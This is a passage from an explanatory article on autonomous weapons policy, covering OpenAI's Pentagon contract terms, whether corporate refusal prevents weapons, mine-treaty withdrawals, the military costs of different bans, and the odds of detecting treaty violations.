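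OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The published wording on weapons applied where law or department policy requires human control, so its strength depends partly on that policy. OpenAI also planned to run its models only in data centres, where it could keep its own safeguards, and not on the weapons themselves.

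The dispute shows that a company can refuse a powerful customer, but that refusing can seriously harm the company. It doesn't show that the refusal prevented any weapon. The Pentagon had another supplier almost at once, and a drone that recognises tanks doesn't need a large language model from either company. A company also can't enforce a condition if it can't see whether the customer is meeting it. Its filters for weapons requests work poorly even on its own computers, and on a classified network it may have to rely on what the customer tells it.

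### Does restraint help whoever does not comply?

Opponents of strict rules argue that such rules would weaken only the countries that obey them. If one army keeps a pilot in control of every drone and its enemy doesn't, jamming will stop more of the first army's drones. The mine ban treaty supports this concern. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave it. They had come to fear an invasion by Russia, which had never joined, and no longer thought the ban was worth the risk.

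How much an army loses by limiting its autonomous weapons depends on the rule. A ban on all autonomous targeting would rule out the guns that protect ships from missiles, which few navies would accept. Armies would lose less from a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people, since they could still use them against tanks, radars and missiles. They would still lose something in a war like Ukraine's, where much of the fighting is against small groups of infantry, though pilots can control drones through fibre-optic cables, which jamming can't disrupt. An army also loses little by giving up a weapon that often attacks the wrong target.

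Large-scale cheating is also easier to detect. Suppose investigators recover readable software from 5% of illegal autonomous drones after they strike. A government that uses five drones has a 1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23% chance of being caught, and one that uses 100 has a chance of more than 99%. A government might therefore escape detection if it used a few drones for an assassination, but a fleet large enough to change a war would leave plenty of evidence. Encryption or self-erasing software could greatly reduce the 5% recovery rate.

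To stop a violator they have caught, other states would still have to impose sanctions, arm the victim or drop their own restraint, and they may hesitate if the violator is a major power or an ally. Terrorist groups won't sign a treaty, so the part of an agreement that would help against them is a promise by governments not to supply such weapons and to guard their own stocks. Inspectors could check compliance with that promise better than they can check software, because finished drones have to be stored and shipped.
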